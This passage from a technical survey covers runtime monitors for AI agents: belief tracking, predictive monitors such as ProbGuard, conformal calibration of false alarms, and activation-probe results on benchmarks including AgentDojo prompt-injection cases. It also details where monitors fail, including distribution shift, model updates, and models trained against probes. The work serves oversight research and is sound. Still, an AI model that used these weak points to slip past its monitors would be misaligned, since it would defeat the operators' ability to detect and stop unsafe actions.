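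Working out the worst case step by step takes a lot of computation, because each set of choices leads to its own probabilities. Junges and colleagues constructed models with 2*n* + 1 states in which a monitor has to keep 2<sup>*n*</sup> sets of probabilities. Rounding small probabilities down to zero is unsafe, since a later observation can make one of them decisive. Their alternative algorithm builds a copy of the model for each step of the trace and solves the problem all at once. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its memory use grows with the length of the run.

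### Predicting how a run will end

The rule "Always, if a request arrives, then eventually an acknowledgement" stays undecided after any finite number of steps, even when every label is correct. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) presents a monitor that predicts whether such rules will hold. The method assumes a finite-state Markov chain whose current state is observable but whose transition probabilities are unknown.

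1. Once the current state has occurred before, the monitor builds a chain from the states and transitions seen so far, and sets each transition's probability to its observed frequency. No other chain is more likely to have produced the trace.
2. This chain eventually stays within one group of states and visits each of them again and again. The rule therefore holds with probability 0 or 1 in this chain, a result known as a zero-one law, and the monitor reports "false" or "true" accordingly.
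3. The prediction can fail only if the real system has a way out of that group which the run has not yet taken. Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least *p*, and the run has left each state in the group at least *m* times. A chain with such an exit is then at most (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup> times as likely to have produced the trace as the chain from step 1.

The monitor's confidence value is the inverse of this factor, (1/(1 − *p*))<sup>*m*</sup>. If *p* is 5%, it takes 90 departures from each state to reach a confidence of about 100. This is a likelihood ratio, so it does not mean that the verdict has a 99% chance of being right. Fischer avoids giving that probability because it would require a prior over possible systems, which makes little sense for a system that someone designed.

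Applying this to an agent is difficult. If the state includes all the text the agent has received, no state ever repeats, and the verdict remains inconclusive. If a developer reduces the state to a few atoms, states repeat, but their labels have to be right. If a classifier always labels ignored requests as acknowledged, the monitor predicts that the rule will hold, and its confidence grows without limit as the run continues. Fischer leaves partly observed states to future work.

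*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for language-model agents that also predicts the future from labels it takes as given. One of its rules says that a household agent must not stay out of the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. Three atoms describe the state: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. The developers record runs, count the transitions between combinations of values, and turn the counts into a Markov chain. The household agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 transitions (about 17%) from the state where it was in the kitchen with the stove off. The developers add 1 to the count of every physically possible transition so that a rare one does not get a probability of zero.

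At run time, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both responses on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task:

| Response | Minimum probability of staying safe | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
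|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent at a probability threshold of 0.9 led to fewer unsafe outcomes and more completed tasks than stopping it at 0.5. The setting with the lowest rate of unsafe outcomes also kept the agent from doing most of its work.

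Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also applied ProbGuard to Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. It gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but its warnings came only 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but this required a threshold of 0.7, at which ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive. They call the probabilities well calibrated, but they measured warning times and false alarms without comparing predicted with actual rates the way Stoller and colleagues had.

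One calculation can include both kinds of uncertainty. Junges and colleagues assign each state a risk, such as the chance of a crash within a given number of steps, and weight it by the probability of being in that state. Suppose an armed office agent has a 60% chance of later sending a message without approval, and an unarmed agent has a 0.1% chance of later breaking the rule. A monitor that treated the probe's firing at step 3 as proof that the agent was armed would report a risk of 60%. If the agent has a 7.5% probability of being armed, the risk is 0.075 × 60% + 0.925 × 0.1%, or about 4.6%.

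Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues used a combination of this kind to allocate limited monitoring resources, observing more events where a violation seemed likely soon. An agent's operator could likewise run a compute-heavy classifier only when the estimated risk is high.

The methods differ in what they leave uncertain and what they take as known:

| Work | What is uncertain | What it takes as known |
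|---|---|---|
| Wilcox | the system's hidden state | a model of the system and its sensors |
| Stoller and colleagues | events the monitor missed | the recorded events, and a model learned from complete traces |
| Junges and colleagues | the hidden state and, through the risk values, the future | models of the world and its sensors, apart from the probabilities of some choices |
| Fischer | how the run will continue | every state visited, and the lowest possible transition probability |
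| Wang, Poskitt and colleagues | how the run will continue | the atom values at every step, and a chain learned from recorded runs |

### When the inputs are wrong

A belief-tracking monitor always produces a probability, even if the numbers it starts from are wrong. In the example of a lasting condition and two firings, changing only the prior from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 lowers the final probability from 86.5% to 39%. A monitor that blocks messages above 50% would then let the message through. Test sets seldom help to find the right prior because they contain many attacks, and attackers can change the attack rate at any time.

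An operator who is unsure of the prior can use a range. For priors between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the probability after two firings is between 39% and 98%. A wide range shows the operator that the decision depends on the prior. In a doctoral thesis, Badings (2025) computes such upper and lower bounds for systems whose starting state an observer has to infer from uncertain observations.

The example used only whether the probe fired. A monitor can learn more from the score itself, but then the score has to be calibrated: among examples with a score of 0.9, 90% should be positive. Even a calibrated score depends on how common positives were in the data behind the calibration. If *s* is the score and π the share of positives in that data, the score multiplies the odds by

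[*s* / (1 − *s*)] / [π / (1 − π)].

If a score is calibrated on equal numbers of positives and negatives, a value of 0.9 multiplies the prior odds by 9. If the prior probability is one in 1,000, the updated probability is about 0.9%, not 90%.

Calibration errors compound over repeated readings. If an overconfident probe gives a score of 0.99 where 0.90 would be right, it multiplies the odds by 99 instead of 9, so the odds are 11 times too high after one such reading and 121 times too high after two. Stoller and colleagues' comparison of bins could reveal this overconfidence, but it requires many labelled steps when events are rare. If *inj* is true at one step in 1,000 and the probe detects 80% of these cases, someone has to label about 12,500 steps to find ten correct firings. A threshold fixed on held-out runs doesn't need calibrated scores, because only their order matters, but it doesn't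 give the probability that a particular run contains a violation.

The transition model can be wrong in ways that more data will not fix. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues point out that their chain ignores everything about the past that the atoms do not record, and that their statistical guarantee does not cover an inadequate choice of atoms. Their 30 runs per task were also too few for that guarantee, which would have needed at least 530 for the household tasks. A model learned from old runs may also not describe new ones. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026), which concerns rules that an AI system proposes to revise, states that a bound based on completed samples applies to future operation only under an additional assumption of stability. An update to the agent's language model could violate that assumption.

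Finally, the update multiplies the evidence from separate readings, which is correct only if their errors are independent once the hidden state is known. The earlier bounds show how far dependent errors can move run-level rates, and they affect a belief just as much. Suppose a false firing has a 50% chance of repeating at the next step, while real detections stay at 80%. The second firing then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 instead of 80, and the probability after two firings is 11% instead of 86.5%. If the agent opens the same email twice and the probe gives the same score both times, the second reading adds nothing and the probability stays at 7.4%. A developer can reduce this error by adding the shared cause of the false firings to the hidden state, such as whether the current email uses a template that triggers the probe, but only if that cause is already known.

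## Guarantees from calibration, and when they lapse

A developer can limit a monitor's false alarm rate without knowing why its probes make mistakes or whether those mistakes are related. To do this, the developer treats the atoms and the rule as one scorer that gives each run a single number, and sets the alarm threshold from the scores of harmless runs.

### One score per run

For the office rule, each step at which the agent sends a message has a value, which is the highest *inj* score since the latest approval. The run's score is the highest of these values. With a threshold *c*, the monitor raises an alarm exactly when the run's score is above *c*. In the office run with *inj* scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the agent sends messages at steps 2 and 5, so the run's score is 0.6 after step 2 and 0.8 after step 5. If a rule has several learned atoms, the score can be the highest robustness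 of its alarm condition over the run.

The developer then collects *m* runs that do not violate the rule and that played no part in training the probe. The simplest threshold is the highest score among them. Let *q* be the score that harmless runs exceed with a probability of exactly 5%. The threshold is too low only if all *m* runs scored below *q*. Each run does so with a probability of 95%, so for independent runs the chance is 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>. This is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.9% for 59. With 59 harmless runs, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that at most 5% of future harmless runs will raise an alarm. For a target rate α and an accepted risk δ of a threshold that is too low, the minimum is

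*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| Target for false alarms per run | Harmless runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The argument holds however the errors at different steps are related, because each run counts once, and it works for any score, however crude. With more runs, the developer can use a lower threshold and catch more violations. At the 5% target, the developer can set the threshold at the second-highest score with 93 harmless runs and at the third-highest with 124. Gao shows that ties between scores only make the bound more conservative, as long as the monitor flags only scores strictly above the threshold.

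Certifying a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. In the earlier example, where one run in 1,000 is violating and the monitor detects 80% of them, half of the alarms are real only if the false-alarm rate per run is about 0.08%. Certifying that rate takes about 3,700 harmless runs.

Schirmer and colleagues also use a weaker guarantee, which limits the average false-alarm rate across all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. For a 5% target, it needs only 19 harmless runs. But with 19 runs, the actual rate exceeds 5% for about 38% of possible calibration sets, and the developer cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

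The runs also have to be independent. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) advises treating related images, such as several of the same specimen, as one unit. Likewise, 59 runs on emails written from one template may count as only one observation of how the probe responds to that template.

Well-calibrated probabilities are no substitute for this procedure. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a calibrated score states the probability that a run will succeed. Out of 100,000 runs, 99,000 have a score of 0.5%, and 495 of them succeed. The other 1,000 have a score of 50%, and 500 of them succeed. A monitor that flags every run with a score of 1% or less flags 495 of the 995 successful runs, so its false-alarm rate is about 50%, not the 1% maximum that the threshold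 might suggest.

### Calibrating atoms or the verdict

A developer could instead calibrate each learned atom separately. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* does this to limit missed detections. Its monitor labels an atom true when a camera image is close enough to a reference in a learned representation space. For each calibration run, the method records the largest distance among the images for which the atom really holds, then sets the threshold from these values. With a chosen probability, the monitor then detects every step of a new run where the atom really holds.

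The same approach works for false alarms, using an atom's highest score over the steps where it is actually false. By the polarity argument, if the alarm condition uses every learned atom without "not", a run can cause a false alarm only if at least one of them is wrongly true. But the atoms have to share the error budget. With three learned atoms, a total target of 5% and 95% confidence overall, each atom gets a third of the 5% error target and a third of the 5% chance that the guarantee fails, so the minimum rises from 59 to 244 runs. Each atom's threshold also has to allow for high scores at steps where the rule does not depend on that atom, such as after the agent has sent its last message.

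Calibrating the final verdict avoids both drawbacks and needs only one label per run, but the threshold is then valid for only one rule. If the operator changes "send a message" to "send a message or delete a file", the run scores change and the developer has to calculate a new threshold. Thresholds for separate atoms remain valid for any new rule that uses the atoms with the same polarity.

### Four benchmarks at locked thresholds

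In an October 2026 audit, Gao applied run-level calibration to activation monitors on four benchmarks. Each benchmark has its own unit, meaning whatever an operator would count at most one alarm for.

| Benchmark | What the monitor predicts | Unit | Calibration units without the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | whether a prompt describes a high-stakes situation | one prompt | 69 |
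| LASR | whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | one request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will carry out a planted goal | one security case with ten attempts | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | whether a web agent will fail its task | one task template | 23 |

Gao compared monitors that used the visible text, the activations or both, and fixed each threshold before the test. The target was false alarms on at most 5% or 10% of units, with 95% confidence.

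| Monitor | AUC | Detected at 5% target | False alarms | Detected at 10% target | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, both | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR, both | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, activation at the last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, both | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
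| AgentDojo, mean activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activation | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

Before calculating these rates, Gao set a minimum of 80% detection at both targets, but no monitor reached it. Adding activations to the text did help on the first two benchmarks. At the 5% target, it raised detection by 26 percentage points on Models Under Pressure and by 11 on LASR.

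The mean-activation monitor has the highest AUC of the AgentDojo monitors (0.922), but at the 5% target it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted goal. The AUC is based on scores for single attempts, while an alarm depends on the highest score in a case. The threshold was the second-highest of the 100 calibration maxima, so two harmless cases with extreme scores were enough to raise it above every score in those 38 cases, though two such cases hardly change an AUC.

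The benchmarks failed for different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

ST-WebAgentBench had 23 calibration units, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% false-alarm target. No finite threshold qualified, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention because a false-alarm rate of zero would look like a success in a results table. More harmless runs would solve the problem.

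**Poor separation.** LASR had plenty of calibration data and its false alarms stayed within both targets, but too many of the cases it should have caught scored below the threshold. Assigning more of the data to calibration did not help. The probe has to separate cases better at the high scores where the threshold lies, and training for a high AUC may not achieve that. In an exploratory test, Gao trained the activation probe to separate cases only in the range of 0% to 10% false alarms. The AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% target rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt for the 5% target lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

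The guarantee can lapse when test cases come from a different distribution than the calibration cases. On AgentDojo, the threshold for the 10% target was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores. If the distributions had matched, about 4 of the 75 test cases with a harmless attempt would have exceeded it. With the last-token activation monitor, 14 exceeded it. The probability of 14 or more under matching distributions is 0.17%, so chance is a poor explanation. The calibration and test cases used different user tasks, and the scores of harmless attempts evidently differed between the two sets. More calibration runs on the same calibration tasks would not have fixed this mismatch.

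The AgentDojo figures do not apply directly to an agent that attempts each task once. Ten attempts give a harmless case ten chances to produce a high score, and 31 cases count as both harmless and harmful because their attempts included both kinds. The test also covers only one type of attack and one layer of a fairly small model, so it does not show how often activation monitors fail in general.

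### A test that accumulates evidence

Like the margin of an "always" rule, a run's highest score can be the same for one suspicious step as for ten. Sadhuka and colleagues' method, E-valuator, uses the whole sequence of scores instead. It compares two explanations for the scores *S*<sub>1</sub>, …, *S*<sub>t</sub> so far: that they come from a run that will succeed, with density *p*<sub>1</sub>, or from one that will fail, with density *p*<sub>0</sub>. The evidence for failure is

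*M*<sub>t</sub> = *p*<sub>0</sub>(*S*<sub>1</sub>, …, *S*<sub>t</sub>) / *p*<sub>1</sub>(*S*<sub>1</sub>, …, *S*<sub>t</sub>).

If the run is going to succeed, the expected value of *M* after the next step equals its present value. *M* then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar. The gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however long the game lasts. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, which is Ville's inequality. A monitor that raises an alarm when *M* reaches 20 therefore has a run false-alarm rate of at most 5%, even though it checks after every step and nobody knows in advance how long the run will be. Sadhuka and colleagues also show that when the run is going to fail, no other statistic with this property grows faster on average, measured on a logarithmic scale.

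The two densities are unknown in practice, so E-valuator estimates *M* with a logistic regression for each step, trained on one part of the calibration data. Estimation errors break the fair-game property, so 1/α is no longer a safe threshold. E-valuator therefore takes the highest *M* from each successful run in the other part of the data and sets the threshold from the order statistics of these maxima, as in the office example. This restores the guarantee however bad the estimates are, although bad estimates reduce detection.

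Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks. These are the results on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a false-alarm target of 40%:

| Method | Failing runs detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score with a threshold at the target | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated *M*, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
| Raw score, threshold from order statistics | 36% | 12% |
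| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

E-valuator detects more than twice as many failing runs as the other method that stays within the target. The 40% target makes sense for saving tokens on runs likely to fail, but a safety monitor would need a far lower one.

Schirmer and colleagues got a less favourable result for E-valuator. In their tests on mathematics problems and harmful conversations, a single threshold on the raw score performed about as well and raised alarms earlier. One variant of E-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limit on a Mistral model at the 5% and 10% targets. Detection depended heavily on the quality of the score. With a false-alarm target of about 30%, monitors caught over 90% of wrong solutions when they used a model trained to check reasoning steps, but only about half when they used token probabilities from the model that wrote the solution. The two papers used different scores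 and tasks, so a developer would have to test both methods on their own data.

For a temporal monitor, E-valuator could use the rule's margin after each step as its score. The guarantee would still hold, but an alarm would no longer indicate the step at which the formula became true, because *M* can rise when a run resembles earlier violations, even if the agent has not sent anything.

### Temporal atoms that new rules can share

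Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, found a way to calibrate once for many rules. Their monitor receives only camera images and has to certify rules about distances and speeds. It starts from a fixed dictionary of temporal atoms, such as "the space in front has been clear for the last 16 steps", and predicts the robustness of each one. The calibration works as follows:

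1. For each calibration run, record the largest amount by which the monitor overestimated any atom at any step, after scaling the atoms to make their errors comparable.
2. Choose a radius that is at least as large as this error in a new run with a probability of, say, 90%.
3. Subtract the radius, scaled back to each atom's units, from every prediction. With 90% probability, all the resulting values are lower bounds on the true ones throughout the run.

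Any rule that joins dictionary atoms with "and" and "or" then inherits a valid lower bound, because the minimum or maximum of lower bounds is never higher than the minimum or maximum of the true values. If the lower bounds for two atoms are 2.5 and 0.7, the true margin of "both hold" is at least 0.7. An operator can therefore write a new rule after calibration and use it immediately. A second theorem shows that the dictionary cannot be smaller. Each atom is itself a permitted rule, so anything that lets the monitor evaluate all the rules must determine every atom.

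A monitor can instead predict only the current distances and speeds, store them, and apply the temporal operators afterwards. Its prediction task is easier, but its radius has to cover the worst error over all the stored steps. In a simulation of a robot among pedestrians, for a rule that looked back 16 steps, this monitor's radius was 2.25, compared with 0.56 for the monitor that predicted temporal atoms directly. For a rule that looked back only one step, it did better, with a radius of 0.21 compared with 0.33.

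These figures are more favourable than they would be under the shared guarantee, because Hoxha and colleagues calculated them separately for each rule from stored errors, and for a randomly chosen moment in the run. Requiring the guarantee to hold for the entire run cut the share of steps that the temporal-atom monitor could certify for the 16-step rule from 87% to 37%. On real driving data from Waymo, one combination of three safety conditions held 34% of the time. The monitor could certify it at 2.6% of steps when the guarantee applied to a random moment, and at none when it applied to the whole run.

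The two theorems don't depend on images, so the predictions could come from activations. The calibration data is harder to get, because a simulator provides the true distance to a pedestrian, but nobody can say by what margin a language model has adopted an instruction. At best, a person can label the atom true or false at each step.

True-or-false labels are enough for a simpler version. The developer could make the office monitor's armed condition a dictionary atom, scored by the highest *inj* score since the latest approval. From each of 59 runs, they would take the highest score at any step where the monitor should not have been armed, and use the largest of these as the threshold. They could then be 95% confident that the monitor is wrongly armed at some point in at most 5% of new runs. The same limit applies to false alarms from all rules of the form "armed and *X*" combined, where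 *X* is a logged atom such as sending, deleting or paying. If the developer knows that the calibration runs contain no planted instructions, nobody has to label individual steps, because the correct value is "not armed" throughout. A similar guarantee against missed injections would need runs in which the agent took up a planted instruction, with the steps labelled.

### New tasks and new users

All of these guarantees assume that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured in *Beyond AUROC* how detectors of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) perform on four open models when this assumption fails. They set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. MTK, a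 detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, flagged between 12% and 27% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. A linear probe on Llama-2 flagged 20%.

Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false alarms back under control, but it also showed that the detectors mostly missed some types of attack, including some for which their AUC was high. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting detection separately for each type of attack.

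A smaller change can also void the guarantee. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a text-similarity guardrail whose threshold flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies. If those replies were independent, this would support an upper limit of about 1.5% on the false-alarm rate. The guardrail flagged 7.8% of harmless replies for one model and 35.9% for another when the request templates and source formats were new.

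*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives a general bound for such cases. The average false-alarm rate after a shift is at most α plus the total-variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. If 10% of an agent's harmless runs are now of a kind that never occurred during calibration and the rest are unchanged, the distance is 10%, and a 5% limit becomes 15%. The bound is hard to use because the operator seldom knows the distance, and a small sample of new runs cannot establish it without further assumptions.

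Developers often calibrate on known tasks anyway because they have no others. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a paper on robot monitoring, calls this standard practice and says its guarantee holds only approximately for unseen tasks. Gao's results on AgentDojo suggest that the approximation can be off by a factor of two for agents.

### Model updates

A probe depends on one model's activations, and operators change their models often. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Some updates quantized the model, which stores its weights with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which adds a small set of trained weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. Repeating this across layers and training samples gave 2,520 comparisons.

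| Update | Share of probes whose AUC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Quantization, by type | 0.8% to 3.3% |
| LoRA | 43% |
| QLoRA | 54% |

The damage depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 for 57% of the probes for private information, 36% of those for harmful requests, 21% of those for high-stakes situations and 8% of those that separated unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the median drop in detection rate was 14 percentage points for private information and 9 for harmful requests.

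The information usually survived the update, since probes retrained on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 damaged probes in the test, though the criterion was lenient. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70. The probes for private information did return to roughly their original level.

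*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports much greater stability. Probes for harmful requests, trained on four base models, kept nearly the same AUC on later versions of those models that had learned to reason or to follow instructions. On the main dataset, XSTest, the changes in AUC were between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. The two papers agree more than they seem to, because Duan's most stable probes also used XSTest.

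A stable AUC does not make the old threshold safe, though. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On the reasoning models, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38% to 68%, even though the ranking of the prompts had hardly changed.

After an update, the developer therefore needs a new calibration set, even if the probe still ranks cases well and even after a successful repair. The set must come from new runs by the updated agent, because replaying old transcripts through the new model easily produces new scores but does not show how the new model would have acted. If the new model reads more emails per task than the old one, for example, the probe has more chances to fire in each run.

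The guarantee also lapses if the model adapts to its monitor, even if a newly fitted probe would work nearly as well as before. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that new probes did work nearly as well after models were trained against probes.

### Interventions and rules chosen afterwards

Calibration runs usually come from an agent that no monitor interrupts. If the deployed monitor acts only when it raises an alarm, a monitored run is the same as an unmonitored one until the first alarm, so the limit on the share of harmless runs with any alarm still holds. That limit does not cover how many alarms follow the first, because the calibration runs do not show how the agent reacts to a blocked message.

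The limit on the first alarm also fails if the monitor intervenes earlier, for example by asking for confirmation at a lower threshold or adding a reminder to the agent's prompt. The developer then has to collect calibration runs with these interventions switched on. Gao similarly points out that a system that stops at its first alarm prevents retries, so it needs its own calibration and test.

The developer must also choose the rule before looking at the calibration scores. Suppose they write 20 versions of the office rule and set a threshold for each from the same 59 runs. Each threshold has a 4.9% chance of being too low. If these chances were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one threshold was too low. A developer who then picks the version that catches the most violations is more likely to pick one whose threshold is too low.

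One remedy is to choose the rule on some of the runs and calibrate it on the others. Another is to fix the list of candidates in advance and divide the 5% risk among them. For 20 candidates, this raises the minimum number of harmless runs from 59 to 117, and the developer can then choose any rule on the list.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, proved a guarantee that allows the same runs to be used for learning a rule and calibrating it. An algorithm combines simple logged conditions into a rule, such as "a tool call failed and the agent is repeating an earlier action". At each step, the monitor multiplies its evidence by

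e<sup>λ*X*</sup> / (1 − *p* + *p*e<sup>λ</sup>),

where *X* is 1 if the rule fires and 0 otherwise, *p* is the rate at which it may fire in runs that need no intervention, and λ sets the size of the bet. With *p* = 10% and e<sup>λ</sup> = 4, a firing multiplies the evidence by about 3.1 and a step without one by about 0.77. Three firings in a row bring it from 1 to 29, past the threshold of 20 for a 5% target.

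The machine-checked proof assumes that past and future runs of the same class are interchangeable and that leaving out one run would hardly change what the algorithm learns. In a test on software repairs, the monitor saved 34% of the tokens and intervened in 13.6% of the runs that did not need it. The second assumption, stability, is plausible for a fixed algorithm with enough data. It is much less plausible when a developer rewrites the rule by hand after looking at a few false alarms, so the new rule then needs new calibration runs.
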